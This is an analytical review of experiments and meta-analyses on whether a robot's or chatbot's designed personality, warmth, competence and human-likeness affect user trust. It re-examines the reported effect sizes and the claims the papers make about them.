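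In *A Meta-Analysis of Human Personality and Robot Acceptance in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), Esterwood's team pooled 26 studies and found a positive relationship between users' personality and their acceptance of robots. The relationship varied greatly with the trait, the task, the region and the participants' age and gender balance. "Personality" here is an average of the Big Five traits, with neuroticism reversed so that a higher score is always more desirable. A positive result therefore means roughly that people who describe themselves favourably also describe robots favourably, which could partly reflect a habit of giving generous answers on questionnaires.

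The individual studies behind the average often contradict one another. Esterwood and colleagues describe some studies that linked neuroticism to lower acceptance and others that linked it to higher acceptance. Results for conscientiousness were also mixed. Later papers can make the pattern sound more settled. *Reflecting the Self* (2026), on older adults' reactions to empathic and cold assistive robots, summarises earlier research as linking extraversion, agreeableness and openness to acceptance and trust, and neuroticism to scepticism. This summary fairly describes the usual direction of the results but omits how often the studies disagree.

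These differences between users also add noise to experiments on designed personality. If more of the people assigned to the outgoing robot already like robots, it will look better than it is. Random assignment evens this out in large groups but not reliably in groups of ten or twenty.

### Robots in health care

The case for a designed personality seems especially strong in health care, where a patient may have to accept help with something painful or embarrassing. Esterwood and Robert (2021) found 18 studies on the subject for *A Systematic Review of Human and Robot Personality in Health Care*. Their argument starts with human staff. Nurses and other health workers who are more agreeable, conscientious, extraverted and open tend to perform better, and more neurotic ones tend to perform worse.

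Studies of human staff are a poor guide to robots because these traits seem to work by changing how staff feel about their jobs. In one study that Esterwood and Robert cite, agreeable nurses were more engaged in their work and performed better as a result. In another, extraverted staff felt more committed to their organisation. A robot has no such feelings about its work, so a cheerful voice won't make it more diligent. A personality could still help by changing how patients behave, but only experiments with robots can test that.

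These experiments have produced scattered results. The earlier conference version of the review, *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)* (2020), reports that a robot's extraversion and masculinity had significant effects on performance, but its responsiveness did not. In this literature, "performance" includes how long people spend on a task and whether they comply with the robot, so this result reflects behaviour more directly than most. But the review also lists human-likeness among the common robot personality traits. The effect of a human-like face could therefore count as evidence that personality works, which makes the findings hard to use for anyone deciding how a robot should speak.

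Participants are often not the robot's intended users. Tapus and colleagues (2008) tested whether people would prefer a stroke rehabilitation robot, meant to motivate them during exercises, if its personality matched theirs. The 12 participants were between 18 and 30, much younger than most stroke patients. They spent about 20 minutes with each version and tended to spend longer with one similar to themselves. A patient who has to repeat a tiring exercise every day for months might care either less or more about the robot's manner.

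### Outgoing robots in recent experiments

Oberhofer and colleagues have run one of the largest experiments on robot personality. They showed 401 online workers an animated video of a project meeting from a marketing manager's point of view. The third member of the team was Jamie, a humanoid robot that estimated costs and scheduled meetings. The outgoing version of Jamie spoke 186 words a minute in a lively voice, made wide gestures and stood in the middle of the picture. The reserved version spoke 136 words a minute in a flatter, quieter voice and stood to one side. Both versions said the same things in different styles, which kept the robot's usefulness roughly constant.

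Viewers noticed the difference (d of about 1.0), but they rated the reserved robot 4.77 on a seven-point scale on which low scores mean introverted. That rating is above the midpoint, so the experiment compares a very outgoing robot with a mildly outgoing one.

The outgoing Jamie seemed more human, by 0.64 points. Its effect on viewers' satisfaction with the task was only 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.29. The abstract nevertheless states that extraverted robots "elicit higher task satisfaction than introverted robots". That statement relies on an indirect effect, which the researchers calculated by following a chain of links. The robot's extraversion made it seem more human, seeming human went with seeming able to plan and act, that went with seeming empathic, and seeming empathic went with satisfaction. Multiplying the four estimates gives the effect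 along the chain:

0.641 × 0.173 × 0.432 × 0.355 ≈ 0.017

A second route, through the robot's apparent ability to feel, adds 0.005. Together the two routes come to about 2.5% of a standard deviation, too little for anyone to notice. The calculation also assumes that each link is causal, but the researchers tested only the first experimentally, by assigning people to a robot at random. The other links are correlations between answers in the same questionnaire, and a viewer who enjoyed the video might have given high marks on every question.

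Oberhofer and colleagues didn't measure trust. They chose extraversion partly because outgoing and reserved robots can both do the work, whereas nobody would realistically put a disorganised, uncooperative or unstable robot in a team. That makes extraversion convenient to study but an odd choice for learning about trust, because a robot's talkativeness, unlike its carefulness or good intentions, doesn't bear directly on whether someone should depend on it.

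Extraversion may have opposite effects on different outcomes. Oberhofer and colleagues list earlier experiments in which people found extraverted robots more likeable and more intelligent, and others in which people found them less safe. If perceived safety counts as trust, as it does in the matching meta-analysis, extraversion could raise liking while lowering trust.

Another experiment, *M2HRI* (2026), used a language model to give robots personalities and showed videos of them to 105 people. Each of the five groups that judged personality had only 15 members, so the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences. The researchers chose video so that everyone would see the same interaction, which live robots can't guarantee because they sometimes stumble or mishear. But viewers have nothing at stake, so they aren't vulnerable in the way that Lee and See's definition of trust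 requires.

*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) shows that live experiments with an autonomous robot are feasible. The researcher left the room, and each participant worked alone with a robot that tracked the task and adapted to what the person did. Participants then answered 21 questions about trust. However, the experiment concerned responsive behaviour, which can change how much help a person gets as well as the robot's manner.

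### Good intentions, competence and performance

The clearest robot experiments on rated trust varied the robot's warmth and competence instead of its Big Five traits. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, by Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, reports two of them. Both used one-minute videos of Pepper, a humanoid service robot, in a shell game, where a player hides a small object under one of three shells and shuffles them.

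In the first experiment, with 155 people, the robot guessed where the object was. The competent version was right three times out of four and the incompetent version one time in four, about the rate of blind guessing. In the second, with 157 people, the robot advised a human player. The "warm" robot sympathised after a loss, gave correct advice and cheered when the player won. The "cold" robot belittled the player, gave misleading advice, cheered when the player lost and acted annoyed when the player ignored its advice and won.

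Participants rated trust on two scales. The first measured faith in the robot, for example whether it would provide the best solution when they were unsure. The second measured how well adjectives such as honest, truthful and good described the robot. The d values in the table are calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| What varied | Rating | High version | Low version | d |
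|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Faith in the robot (1–7) | 3.03 | 2.10 | 0.82 |
| Competence | Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.23 | 2.70 | 0.65 |
| Warmth | Faith in the robot (1–7) | 3.40 | 2.90 | 0.35 |
| Warmth | Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.37 | 2.22 | 1.28 |

Competence had the larger effect on faith and warmth had the larger effect on trustworthiness, so which trait seems to matter more depends on the scale used. The largest effect is the least surprising, because the cold robot deliberately misled someone and participants then rated its honesty. As in Samson and Zaleskiewicz's money game, the "cold" partner was hostile, which makes it a poor stand-in for a reserved one.

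The warmth experiment doesn't fully separate the robot's intentions from the results of its advice either. Christoforakos and colleagues tried to do so by making both robots seem to know the right answer. But players won when they followed the warm robot and lost when they followed the cold one. Viewers could reasonably trust the cold robot's advice less because they had seen it fail the player, even if they ignored its tone. A fairer test of manner would have the robot belittle the player but still give correct advice.

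The researchers also varied how human the robot seemed. One version had a name, a voice and gestures, while the other displayed its answers on a tablet. The difference had no detectable effect on either trust rating in either experiment. Faith in the robot was below the middle of the scale in every group, even when the robot was competent or kind. Viewers may have been reluctant to generalise from four guesses about a shell to the robot's advice on other matters.

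In meta-analyses of trust in robots by Hancock and colleagues, the robot's performance, including its reliability and how often it fails or raises false alarms, matters most for trust. Christoforakos and colleagues also cite work by Robinette and colleagues, in which poor performance went with a drop in people's stated trust, and lower trust went with less willingness to use the robot for guidance. That result links performance to a choice as well as a rating, which hardly any of the personality experiments do for personality.

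The size of an effect depends on how much the experimenter varies its cause, so these results don't show that personality is unimportant. A robot that is right three times in four is far more accurate than one that is right only once in four, whereas the two versions of Jamie differed mainly in voice, gestures and position. A robot that insulted its users might lose more trust than one that was wrong 5% of the time. The ranking of performance above personality therefore holds only for the differences researchers tested, although makers probably choose between a lively and a quiet voice more often than between a kind robot and a malicious one.

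When people learn how well a robot performed could also matter. A visitor hears a receptionist robot's voice at once but learns whether its directions were right only after walking to the room. In the shell game, viewers learned the object's location within seconds, and in the first experiment the robot's tablet also displayed the final score, so they had evidence of the robot's performance before they rated their trust. A robot's manner may affect trust more while people are still waiting for such evidence. An experimenter could test this by asking people how much they trust the robot before and after its first mistake.

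## What chatbot experiments found on rated trust

A text chatbot has no body or voice, so an experimenter can change its manner by changing only its words. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) did this in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* They used a personality test to classify 48 people as dominant or submissive, then had each person solve a problem with either a dominant or a submissive computer. Both computers conveyed the same information, but the dominant one made assertions and gave commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The submissive one asked questions and made suggestions, expressed little confidence and went second.

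People gave higher competence ratings to a computer with a personality like their own (p < 0.001), and they found working with it more satisfying. The test statistic implies a d of about 1.0 for competence, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 1.6. Neither computer seemed more competent overall. The design was balanced, so a general preference for one computer couldn't have produced the similarity effect.

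Nass and colleagues reported no trust rating. They argued that people apply the same social rules to computers as to one another, and much of the later research on chatbot personality starts from that idea. Their two computers also differed in how confidently their messages were worded, which could affect trust regardless of the user's personality.

### Low, medium and high personality in a trip planner

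Rahman and Desai measured trust in a trip-planning chatbot, using written instructions that can set each Big Five trait to low, medium or high. They recruited 150 US adults online and assigned 50 to each of three versions, which were low, medium or high on all five traits. Participants had up to ten minutes to plan a one-day summer trip to New York, from choosing a neighbourhood to receiving a timed itinerary.

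Afterwards, participants rated ten statements about trust on a seven-point scale. Five were favourable, such as "The chatbot is dependable" and "I can trust the chatbot". The other five were unfavourable, such as "The chatbot is deceptive", and were scored in reverse, so disagreeing with them raised the trust score. Someone with no reason to suspect a trip planner would score high on these five, which may be why even the low version averaged 5.30.

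| Mean rating | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Intention to use (1–7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Intelligence (1–5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Human-likeness (1–5) | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |

The medium version did best on every rating. On trust, its lead over the low version was about d = 0.5 (interval 0.1 to 0.9, p = 0.011 after correction for three comparisons). Its lead over the high version was about half as large and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38 after correction).

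Rahman and Desai write in their abstract that the medium version significantly outperformed both extremes on all six measures, but in their analysis it significantly beat the high version only on intelligence and likeability. They describe the pattern as an inverted U, in which ratings rise and then fall as personality gets stronger, though the trust ratings are also compatible with a rise that levels off.

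A chatbot with a "low personality" still has a personality. By the usual definitions, one that is low on all five traits is incurious, careless, reserved, uncooperative and tense. Rahman and Desai moved the traits together because they tend to go together in people, so nobody can tell which trait made the difference. If low conscientiousness made the planner seem sloppy, people may have trusted the medium version more because it seemed more capable, and the intelligence ratings fit that explanation. However, about as many people finished every step with the low version (44 of 50) as with the medium (41 of 50) and high (45 of 50) versions, although nobody graded the itineraries they produced.

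The high version's instructions called for gratitude and praise, such as "Great question—thanks for asking!". The participant who compared it to a teenage cheerleader said that this "detracts from the authenticity and credibility of the AI".

Other evidence for moderation is mixed. Rahman and Desai cite Völkel and Kaya (2021), who tested film-recommendation chatbots at different levels of agreeableness and concluded that chatbots need moderate personalities. But in *Interacting with a Chatbot-Based Advising System*, Kuhail, Thomas and colleagues (2022) describe another study by Völkel and colleagues, in which people used a health chatbot repeatedly over four days and ranked the extraverted version first and the average one last. That ranking concerns preference and a single trait, so it doesn't directly contradict the trip-planner result, but it is a reason not to extend a finding from one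 ten-minute session to regular use.

Nobody in the trip-planner experiment used GPT-4o without a personality instruction, so the experiment can't show whether people would trust the medium version more than an ordinary chatbot. Rahman and Desai gave the default model a personality questionnaire 30 times, and it rated itself 5.00 out of 5 for agreeableness every time. Its average ratings were above 4.3 for openness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and 3.65 for extraversion. Rahman and Desai conclude that companies are pushing chatbots towards the intense manner that did worse in their study. But self-ratings are weak evidence of how a model comes across, and the default profile differs from the high version in having only moderate extraversion.

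### Similarity between user and chatbot

Rahman and Desai also tested whether people trust a chatbot more when it resembles them. They coded each of the chatbot's traits as 1, 3 or 5, measured the participant's traits on a scale from 1 to 5, and calculated

similarity = 1 − distance / √80

The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences on the five traits, and its maximum is √80. Similarity correlated with trust at 0.29.

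Most of this correlation probably comes from the differences between the three versions. The average participant scored 4.08 for openness, 3.73 for conscientiousness, 2.63 for extraversion, 4.02 for agreeableness and 3.48 for emotional stability. By the formula, a person with these scores has a similarity of 0.34 to the low version, 0.80 to the medium and 0.62 to the high. Fairly typical people are thus most similar to the medium version, which also had the highest trust ratings, so similarity and trust could correlate even if similarity had no effect on trust. Once the analysis accounted for the version, similarity explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust. That result is borderline (p = 0.049 by one test and 0.084 by another), and similarity explained no significant additional variation in any of the other five ratings.

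Rahman and Desai advise designers to concentrate on extraversion and emotional stability because a mismatch in openness seemed to matter little. But the correlation between trust and a mismatch in openness was −0.20, the same as for extraversion. These correlations have the same weakness as the overall one, so they are a poor basis for choosing which trait to match.

A much larger experiment found little benefit from matching. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people spend three to five minutes discussing a controversial topic, such as the value of space exploration, with a GPT-5 model. The researchers instructed the model to be either extraverted or introverted and to argue for or against. People of all personalities reacted similarly to the extraverted model. Introverted people trusted the introverted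 model less, the opposite of what similarity attraction predicts.

Shared opinions had a much stronger effect. Participants rated a model as more trustworthy, more competent and warmer when it agreed with them. This complicates experiments on agreeableness, because a chatbot instructed to be agreeable may also side with the user more often. Some of the trust attributed to its personality could then come from its agreement with the user.

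Eder and colleagues had about twenty times as many participants as Nass and colleagues and asked about trust itself, so their result deserves more weight here. Both studies could still be right, because dominance isn't the same trait as extraversion and solving a problem together differs from a debate.

### Warmth and competence compared

Kadambi and colleagues varied warmth and competence independently, so their effects can be compared more directly. The 115 participants, mostly young adults (average age 21), each had 18 short conversations with a Gemini 2.0 chatbot about biology, US history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, the chatbot's instructions combined three levels of warmth with three of competence. Each of these participants talked to all nine resulting versions twice and answered one question, "To what extent do you trust this AI?", after each pair of conversations.

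Competence had a larger effect on trust than warmth, even though the instructions listed "trustworthiness" as part of warmth. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.31 points, compared with 0.60 for warmth. The two changes were about equally noticeable, as competence ratings rose by 2.97 points and warmth ratings by 2.83, so the gap doesn't simply reflect a larger change in competence. Trust rose by about 0.78 points for each point of perceived competence and 0.21 for each point of perceived warmth.

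The pattern is clearer with the two steps apart:

| What the instructions changed | Change in the rating of that trait | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Competence, minimal to medium | 2.47 | 1.97 |
| Competence, medium to maximal | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Warmth, minimal to medium | 1.75 | 0.54 |
| Warmth, medium to maximal | 1.08 | 0.06 |

For both competence and warmth, nearly all of the gain in trust came from the step up to the "medium" instruction, but probably for different reasons. The "maximal" instruction made the chatbot seem only slightly more competent than the "medium" one did, and trust rose roughly in proportion. Participants clearly noticed the maximal warmth, but it hardly changed their trust.

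Even the 0.60 gain may overstate the effect of warmth alone. The warmest chatbot also seemed 0.40 points more competent than the least warm one. If each point of perceived competence adds about 0.8 points of trust, that difference could account for roughly half of the gain. But a warm tone may itself make people think a machine is more capable, as an earlier section noted, and in that case the difference in competence is part of how warmth raises trust.

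Among the other 57 participants, whose chatbots varied in two kinds of empathy, trust changed with perceived competence. Telling the chatbot to share the user's feelings made it seem 1.31 points warmer but no more competent, and had no detectable effect on trust. Telling it to take the user's perspective made it seem only 0.32 points warmer but 0.80 points more competent, and raised trust by 0.50 points.

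Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth added about as much trust to an incompetent chatbot as to a competent one (p = 0.90 for a difference). They suggest that friendliness without competence can backfire by making a chatbot more frustrating and less human-like, but their trust ratings show no sign of this.

Participants also met nine versions in a row, so a barely competent chatbot probably looked worse beside a capable one than it would have alone. It was also actually less competent, because the instructions changed its answers as well as its manner. Competence may matter much less when users can't judge it. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) in which people trusted an extraverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was objectively worse. Users can notice a poor answer about a familiar period of US history at once, but they may not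 recognize poor investment advice for years.

The effect sizes that Kadambi and colleagues report need care. For the full effect of competence on trust they give a d of 0.72. Their d values match the t statistic (the estimated difference divided by its standard error) divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom, which depend here on the number of ratings as well as the number of people:

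d = 16.12 / √497 ≈ 0.72

The published 0.72 is not an ordinary d, because 2.31 points would equal 0.72 standard deviations only if the standard deviation were 3.2 points, and ratings from 1 to 7 can't have one much above 3. The standard error suggests that the same person's ratings typically varied by about 1.3 points for reasons other than the instructions, and dividing the 2.31 points by that gives about 1.7. An ordinary d would be somewhat lower, because its standard deviation also includes lasting differences between people. Comparing the published 0.72 with the 0.5 from the trip planner makes the two effects look similar, but the first is 2.31 points on a seven-point scale and the second is 0.49.

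### Agreeable, outgoing and careful advisers

Kuhail and colleagues tested three chatbots that gave the same academic advice, so incompetent answers can't explain their results. The team wrote a neutral script and reworded it to make one chatbot agreeable, one extraverted and one conscientious. All three used messages of similar length and no emojis, and four psychologists correctly identified each one's main trait. Forty-three students in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United States then used all three.

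The students rated their trust in the agreeable adviser at 4.03 out of 5, in the extraverted one at 3.79 and in the conscientious one at 3.60. The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.114). The agreeable and conscientious advisers differed at p = 0.049, but a strict correction for comparing three pairs would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017. However, the team used tests meant for separate groups, although every student rated every chatbot, and tests that compared each student's own ratings might have detected a difference more easily.

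The careful adviser's last place is surprising, given how much competence matters in the Kadambi study. Students tended to describe the chatbots they liked less as incompetent and unhelpful, even though the advice was identical. The questionnaire may partly explain the result. It covered ability and knowledge, but also whether the adviser cared about the student's answers and acted in the student's interest, which gives a friendly adviser an advantage. Some students, however, found the agreeable and extraverted advisers too positive to be believable.

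Kuhail and colleagues conclude that personality made the chatbot seem more authentic and made students want to engage with it more, but their results show only that some personalities did better than others. They had a neutral script but never gave it to the students, so they can't say whether any of the three personalities was better than no designed personality.

Agreeableness also mattered more than extraversion in *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026), an experiment on how older adults respond to explanations from conversational AI, with 35 people in each group. Changing the AI's agreeableness changed trust ratings (p = 0.032 after correction), while changing its extraversion had no detectable effect (p = 0.90). In a separate test, people told high from low agreeableness 97% of the time and high from low extraversion 88% of the time. That difference seems too small to explain why the effect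 of extraversion on trust was so close to zero. Talkativeness may have little bearing on trust, as with the outgoing robot Jamie.

### Does personality add trust, or does a bad manner remove it?

In these experiments, a designed personality may add trust that a chatbot would otherwise lack. Or people may trust a chatbot by default, and a cold or incompetent manner may take some of that trust away. Either way, people should trust a warm chatbot more than a cold one. The difference should show in ratings of a neutral chatbot, which should be close to the cold one's if personality adds trust, and close to the warm one's if coldness removes it.

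The evidence suggests that too little warmth lowers trust, but that warmth beyond a moderate level adds little. In the Kadambi study, trust rose when the chatbot went from minimal to medium warmth and then stayed almost level. The trip planner's ratings also rose from low to medium but no further. In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that warmth didn't detectably raise trust, and they found no sign that it changed opinions or decisions through trust. A 2026 doctoral dissertation, based on three experiments with language-model chatbots, reports the same asymmetry for agreeableness. Disagreeable behaviour greatly reduced trust, while agreeable behaviour added a negligible amount to an already warm baseline.

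The levelling-off is less certain than it looks. In the Kadambi study, the final step in warmth changed trust by 0.06 points, with an interval from roughly −0.22 to 0.34. If trust had kept rising at the same rate per point of perceived warmth as in the first step, the gain would have been about 0.33, which is just inside that interval. The "medium" versions also follow instructions about how to behave, so they aren't truly neutral. The results for the advising chatbots count slightly against the second reading, because users may have trusted the agreeable one more than the conscientious one even though none of the three was cold.

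Neither reading fits competence well. Trust rose with perceived competence at nearly the same rate in both steps, so there is no sign that seeming more capable eventually stops raising trust. The maximal instruction may have been unable to make the model much better than it already was.

The effect of adding warmth therefore depends on how friendly the chatbot already is. An ordinary language model is already friendly, so making it friendlier will probably raise rated trust only a little, while making it curt could lower trust by more. A bank with a terse, scripted chatbot may gain more from added warmth, but it would probably do better to improve the chatbot's answers first.

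## Does seeming human turn personality into trust?

Designers who expect a personality to raise trust often assume that it works by making the machine seem human. That is true only if people trust machines more because the machines seem human. A human-like feature could also raise trust by making a machine more pleasant or easier to understand. Researchers have often tested whether people trust human-like machines more, but have rarely tested why.

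### Two accounts of why people treat machines socially

According to the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory, people apply their social habits to machines without thinking. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, traces the argument to Reeves and Nass in the 1990s, who argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures, mostly other people, behaved socially. A computer that praises its user would therefore set off the same automatic reaction as a person, even if the user knows that it has no feelings. Reeves and Nass distinguished this reaction from anthropomorphism, which they saw as a conscious belief that takes effort to keep up.

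Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo gave a different account in *On seeing human* (2007). They proposed that people see human qualities in things when their knowledge of humans comes to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand what the thing is doing, and when they want company. A robot's face might bring about the first condition, an unexpected refusal the second, and a user's loneliness the third. Designers can change the robot's face but not how lonely its users are, so the same robot may seem more human to one person than to another.

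This theory explains when people see a machine as human, but not when they trust it. People who want to understand a machine might even trust it less. An unpredictable robot, for example, gives its user more reason to wonder what it "wants" and to depend on it less.

If social reactions are automatic, a friendly chatbot could gain trust even from someone who rates it as completely machine-like. If trust instead depends on seeing human qualities in the machine, ratings of human-likeness should rise with trust. Most of the experiments below measured those ratings, so they test the anthropomorphism account better than the automatic one.

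### Politeness to a desktop computer

Heyselaar repeated a 1994 experiment by Nass and colleagues, one of the founding experiments of the "social actors" view. A desktop computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test, and then praised its own teaching. Participants rated the computer's performance either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. People tend to rate an interviewer more kindly when he asks about himself than when someone else asks about him. If they treat computers the same way, they should give higher ratings on the machine that taught them.

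The original experiment had ten people in each group. The average rating was 5.6 when people answered on the same computer and 4.5 when they answered on another, a d of about 1.6. Heyselaar tested 132 people at a Dutch university and found an average of 5.7 in both groups (d = −0.03, interval roughly −0.37 to 0.31). This result is compatible with a small politeness effect but rules out one near the original size, at least for these people and this machine.

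Heyselaar concludes that people react socially only to technology that is new to them. In the early 1990s, most people used computers for typing, and a computer that commented on its own performance was a novelty. If this is right, robots and chatbots will lose their social effect as people get used to them. But Heyselaar didn't test a newer machine, so the experiment can't show that novelty makes the difference. The original result may also have been due to chance, or the original study, with ten people per group, may have overestimated a much smaller effect.

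Another possibility Heyselaar mentions is that people now assume all computers are connected, so participants were polite on both computers. The scores fit this explanation well, since both new groups gave about the same rating as the polite group in 1994. That is weak evidence, because the participants lived in different countries and the studies were almost thirty years apart.

The experiment provides little direct evidence about trust in a chatbot, but it weakens the claim by Reeves and Nass that everyone reacts socially to media, whatever their experience. In *One size fits all?* (2026), people treated robots less considerately than they treat other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a proposed revision of the theory, in which people gradually develop separate habits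 for dealing with machines. If so, someone who has met many cheerful sales chatbots might have learned to be wary of a cheerful one.

### Human-like robots in two meta-analyses

*A Meta-analysis on the Effectiveness of Anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) provides the most favourable evidence on robots. It pooled 78 studies with about 6,000 participants and found that human-like design had an average effect of d = 0.50 across all outcomes. The effect on trust was fairly large, at 0.73, but its interval runs from 0.22 (small) to 1.24 (very large).

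Human-like design had a larger effect on acceptance (0.88) than on people's behaviour (0.32), and it did not reliably improve task performance. This is a reason not to treat the figure for trust as a measure of reliance. When only the description of the robot was human-like, the effect was close to zero (0.05), so calling a robot a colleague, for example, may do little if it still looks and acts like a machine.

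The meta-analysis covers human-like design in general. A face, a human shape and smooth gestures can all make a robot more human-like without giving it a personality, so the figure of 0.73 isn't an estimate of what a friendly or careful manner would add.

Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, found a much smaller effect. They pooled 44 results from 4,147 people on how human-like features affect trust. Some studies had reported only that a result was "not significant". The average correlation was 0.14 when Xu and colleagues counted those results as zero and 0.17 when they left them out. These correspond to a d of about 0.28 and 0.35.

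This is less than half of Roesler and colleagues' estimate, but it lies inside their wide interval, so the two analyses don't contradict each other. The analyses also cover different machines. Xu and colleagues included voice assistants and on-screen characters as well as physical robots, and found that human-like features raised trust more when the robot was physically present. They counted only questionnaire answers as trust, so they excluded studies that measured it by behaviour.

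They also pooled 25 results on social presence, the feeling of being with another social being. A comparison by type of feature is useful here:

| Human-like feature | Social presence (r) | Rated trust (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.07 to 0.08 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Voice | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Language | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Movement | 0.24 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| Face | 0.69 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| All, including other features | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.14 to 0.17 |

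The 0.69 comes from a single study of 24 people. If language raised trust only by making a robot feel like company, it should correlate less strongly with trust than with social presence, because some of the effect would be lost at each step. But it correlates more strongly with trust. The overall figures are also hard to explain through social presence alone. For correlations of 0.17 or 0.18 with social presence to produce correlations of 0.14 or 0.17 with trust, social presence and trust would have to correlate at 0.8 or more, which is implausibly high for two different questionnaires. The two columns come from partly different studies and the estimates are imprecise, so this is only a hint that human-like features also affect trust in other ways.

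One such way is competence. Among the "language" results, Xu and colleagues included a comparison between a robot that made no errors and one that did, with a correlation of about 0.33. In the same experiment, comparing warm with less warm language gave only 0.15. Leaving out the error comparison would lower the average for language only slightly, from 0.22 to about 0.20, but its inclusion shows how easily a better-performing robot can be counted as a more human-like one.

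### Robots that look almost human

The average of 0.73 shouldn't be extended to very lifelike androids, because Roesler and colleagues left out studies of the uncanny valley, the unease that people are supposed to feel at machines that look almost but not quite human. Drawing on his own experience, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested in 1970 that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, suddenly find them eerie when the likeness is close but imperfect, and like them again when they are indistinguishable from humans.

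*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* pooled 49 studies with 3,556 people to test Mori's curve. Liking rose with human-likeness, then levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the scale. The researchers could neither confirm nor reject the sudden drop that Mori predicted, because hardly any studies had tested a robot that people found very human. On the five-point scale, no robot averaged more than 4.14 for human-likeness, and half scored 2.61 or less. The samples were also small, with a median of 21 people.

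Some features also affected human-likeness and liking differently. People rated moving robots as more human than still ones but didn't like them more. They preferred communicative robots to mute ones but didn't rate them as significantly more human. Human-likeness accounted for only about 5% of the differences in liking between samples. These results concern liking rather than trust, and someone could find an android eerie and still trust its directions.

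### Human-like chatbots in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger chatbot studies from Google Research. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. About 68% found it somewhat or completely human-like. Average ratings were higher in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil (3.98 out of 5) than in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea (3.29).

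On rating scales, 75% of participants described the chatbot as conscious to some degree. But when they explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They wrote about the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). About 6% mentioned empathy, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth. These shares are rough because a language model sorted the answers, and even the human coders often disagreed on how to sort them. Still, they suggest that most people judge how human a chatbot seems by things other than a warm personality.

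The second study was an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues independently varied whether a chatbot had a human-like design and whether it was sociable. A chatbot with human-like design had a name such as Alex, a human emoji as its picture, informal language, and replies of varying length and speed. A sociable chatbot was warm and empathic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. Sociability is closer to a designed personality, although informal language could also suggest one.

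Human-like design raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, sociability raised them by 0.18, and the two together raised them by 0.39, compared with a chatbot that had neither. People also sent more messages to the chatbot that had both (d = 0.25), but they didn't find it more intelligent or competent.

The researchers measured trust with a money game like Samson and Zaleskiewicz's, in which participants could send the chatbot any share of 100 points worth real money. Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like chatbots (d = 0.002). Neither human-like design nor sociability made a detectable difference by itself. Questionnaire ratings of trust didn't rise significantly across the whole sample either.

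Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether any effect is too small to matter. It ruled out effects larger than d = 0.20, the limit chosen for the test, which excludes even the low end of Roesler and colleagues' interval for robots.

However, it doesn't exclude a weak link between human-likeness and trust. The rise of 0.39 points in human-likeness is a d of about 0.32. Suppose that each standard deviation of human-likeness adds 0.3 standard deviations of trust (an invented figure). The expected effect on trust is then

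0.32 × 0.3 ≈ 0.10

The interval around the trust-game result runs from about −0.11 to 0.12, so it includes an effect of this size. The experiment is good evidence that adding these features to an ordinary chatbot won't noticeably raise trust. It is weaker evidence that seeming human has no influence on trust, because the features changed human-likeness only modestly. GPT-4o was sociable by default, so even the plainest version probably wasn't very machine-like.

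The game also measured only one kind of trust, which was whether people would trust the chatbot with points. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told participants that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points, which is a good reason to send it few, however friendly it is. Someone might keep all 100 points and still believe what the chatbot says about cooking.

### Differences between countries

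The results by country are exploratory. Human-likeness rose significantly in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, although the abstract states that it rose reliably in all the countries sampled. In Brazil, the human-like features were associated with higher trust on the questionnaire, more desire to use the chatbot again and a greater tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, all three fell when the chatbot had human-like design but was not sociable. This may mean that people there disliked a chatbot that posed as a person but wasn't friendly, so it isn't evidence that a warm personality lowers trust in Japan.

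The researchers show the trust game results by country only in a chart and don't single out any country where people sent more or fewer points. The changes they describe in Brazil and Japan are in self-reported trust.

With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.4 or more. The researchers compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 comparisons. If none of the features had any effect, about five comparisons would still be significant by chance. The team wrote its analysis plan in advance but never formally registered it because of an upload error.

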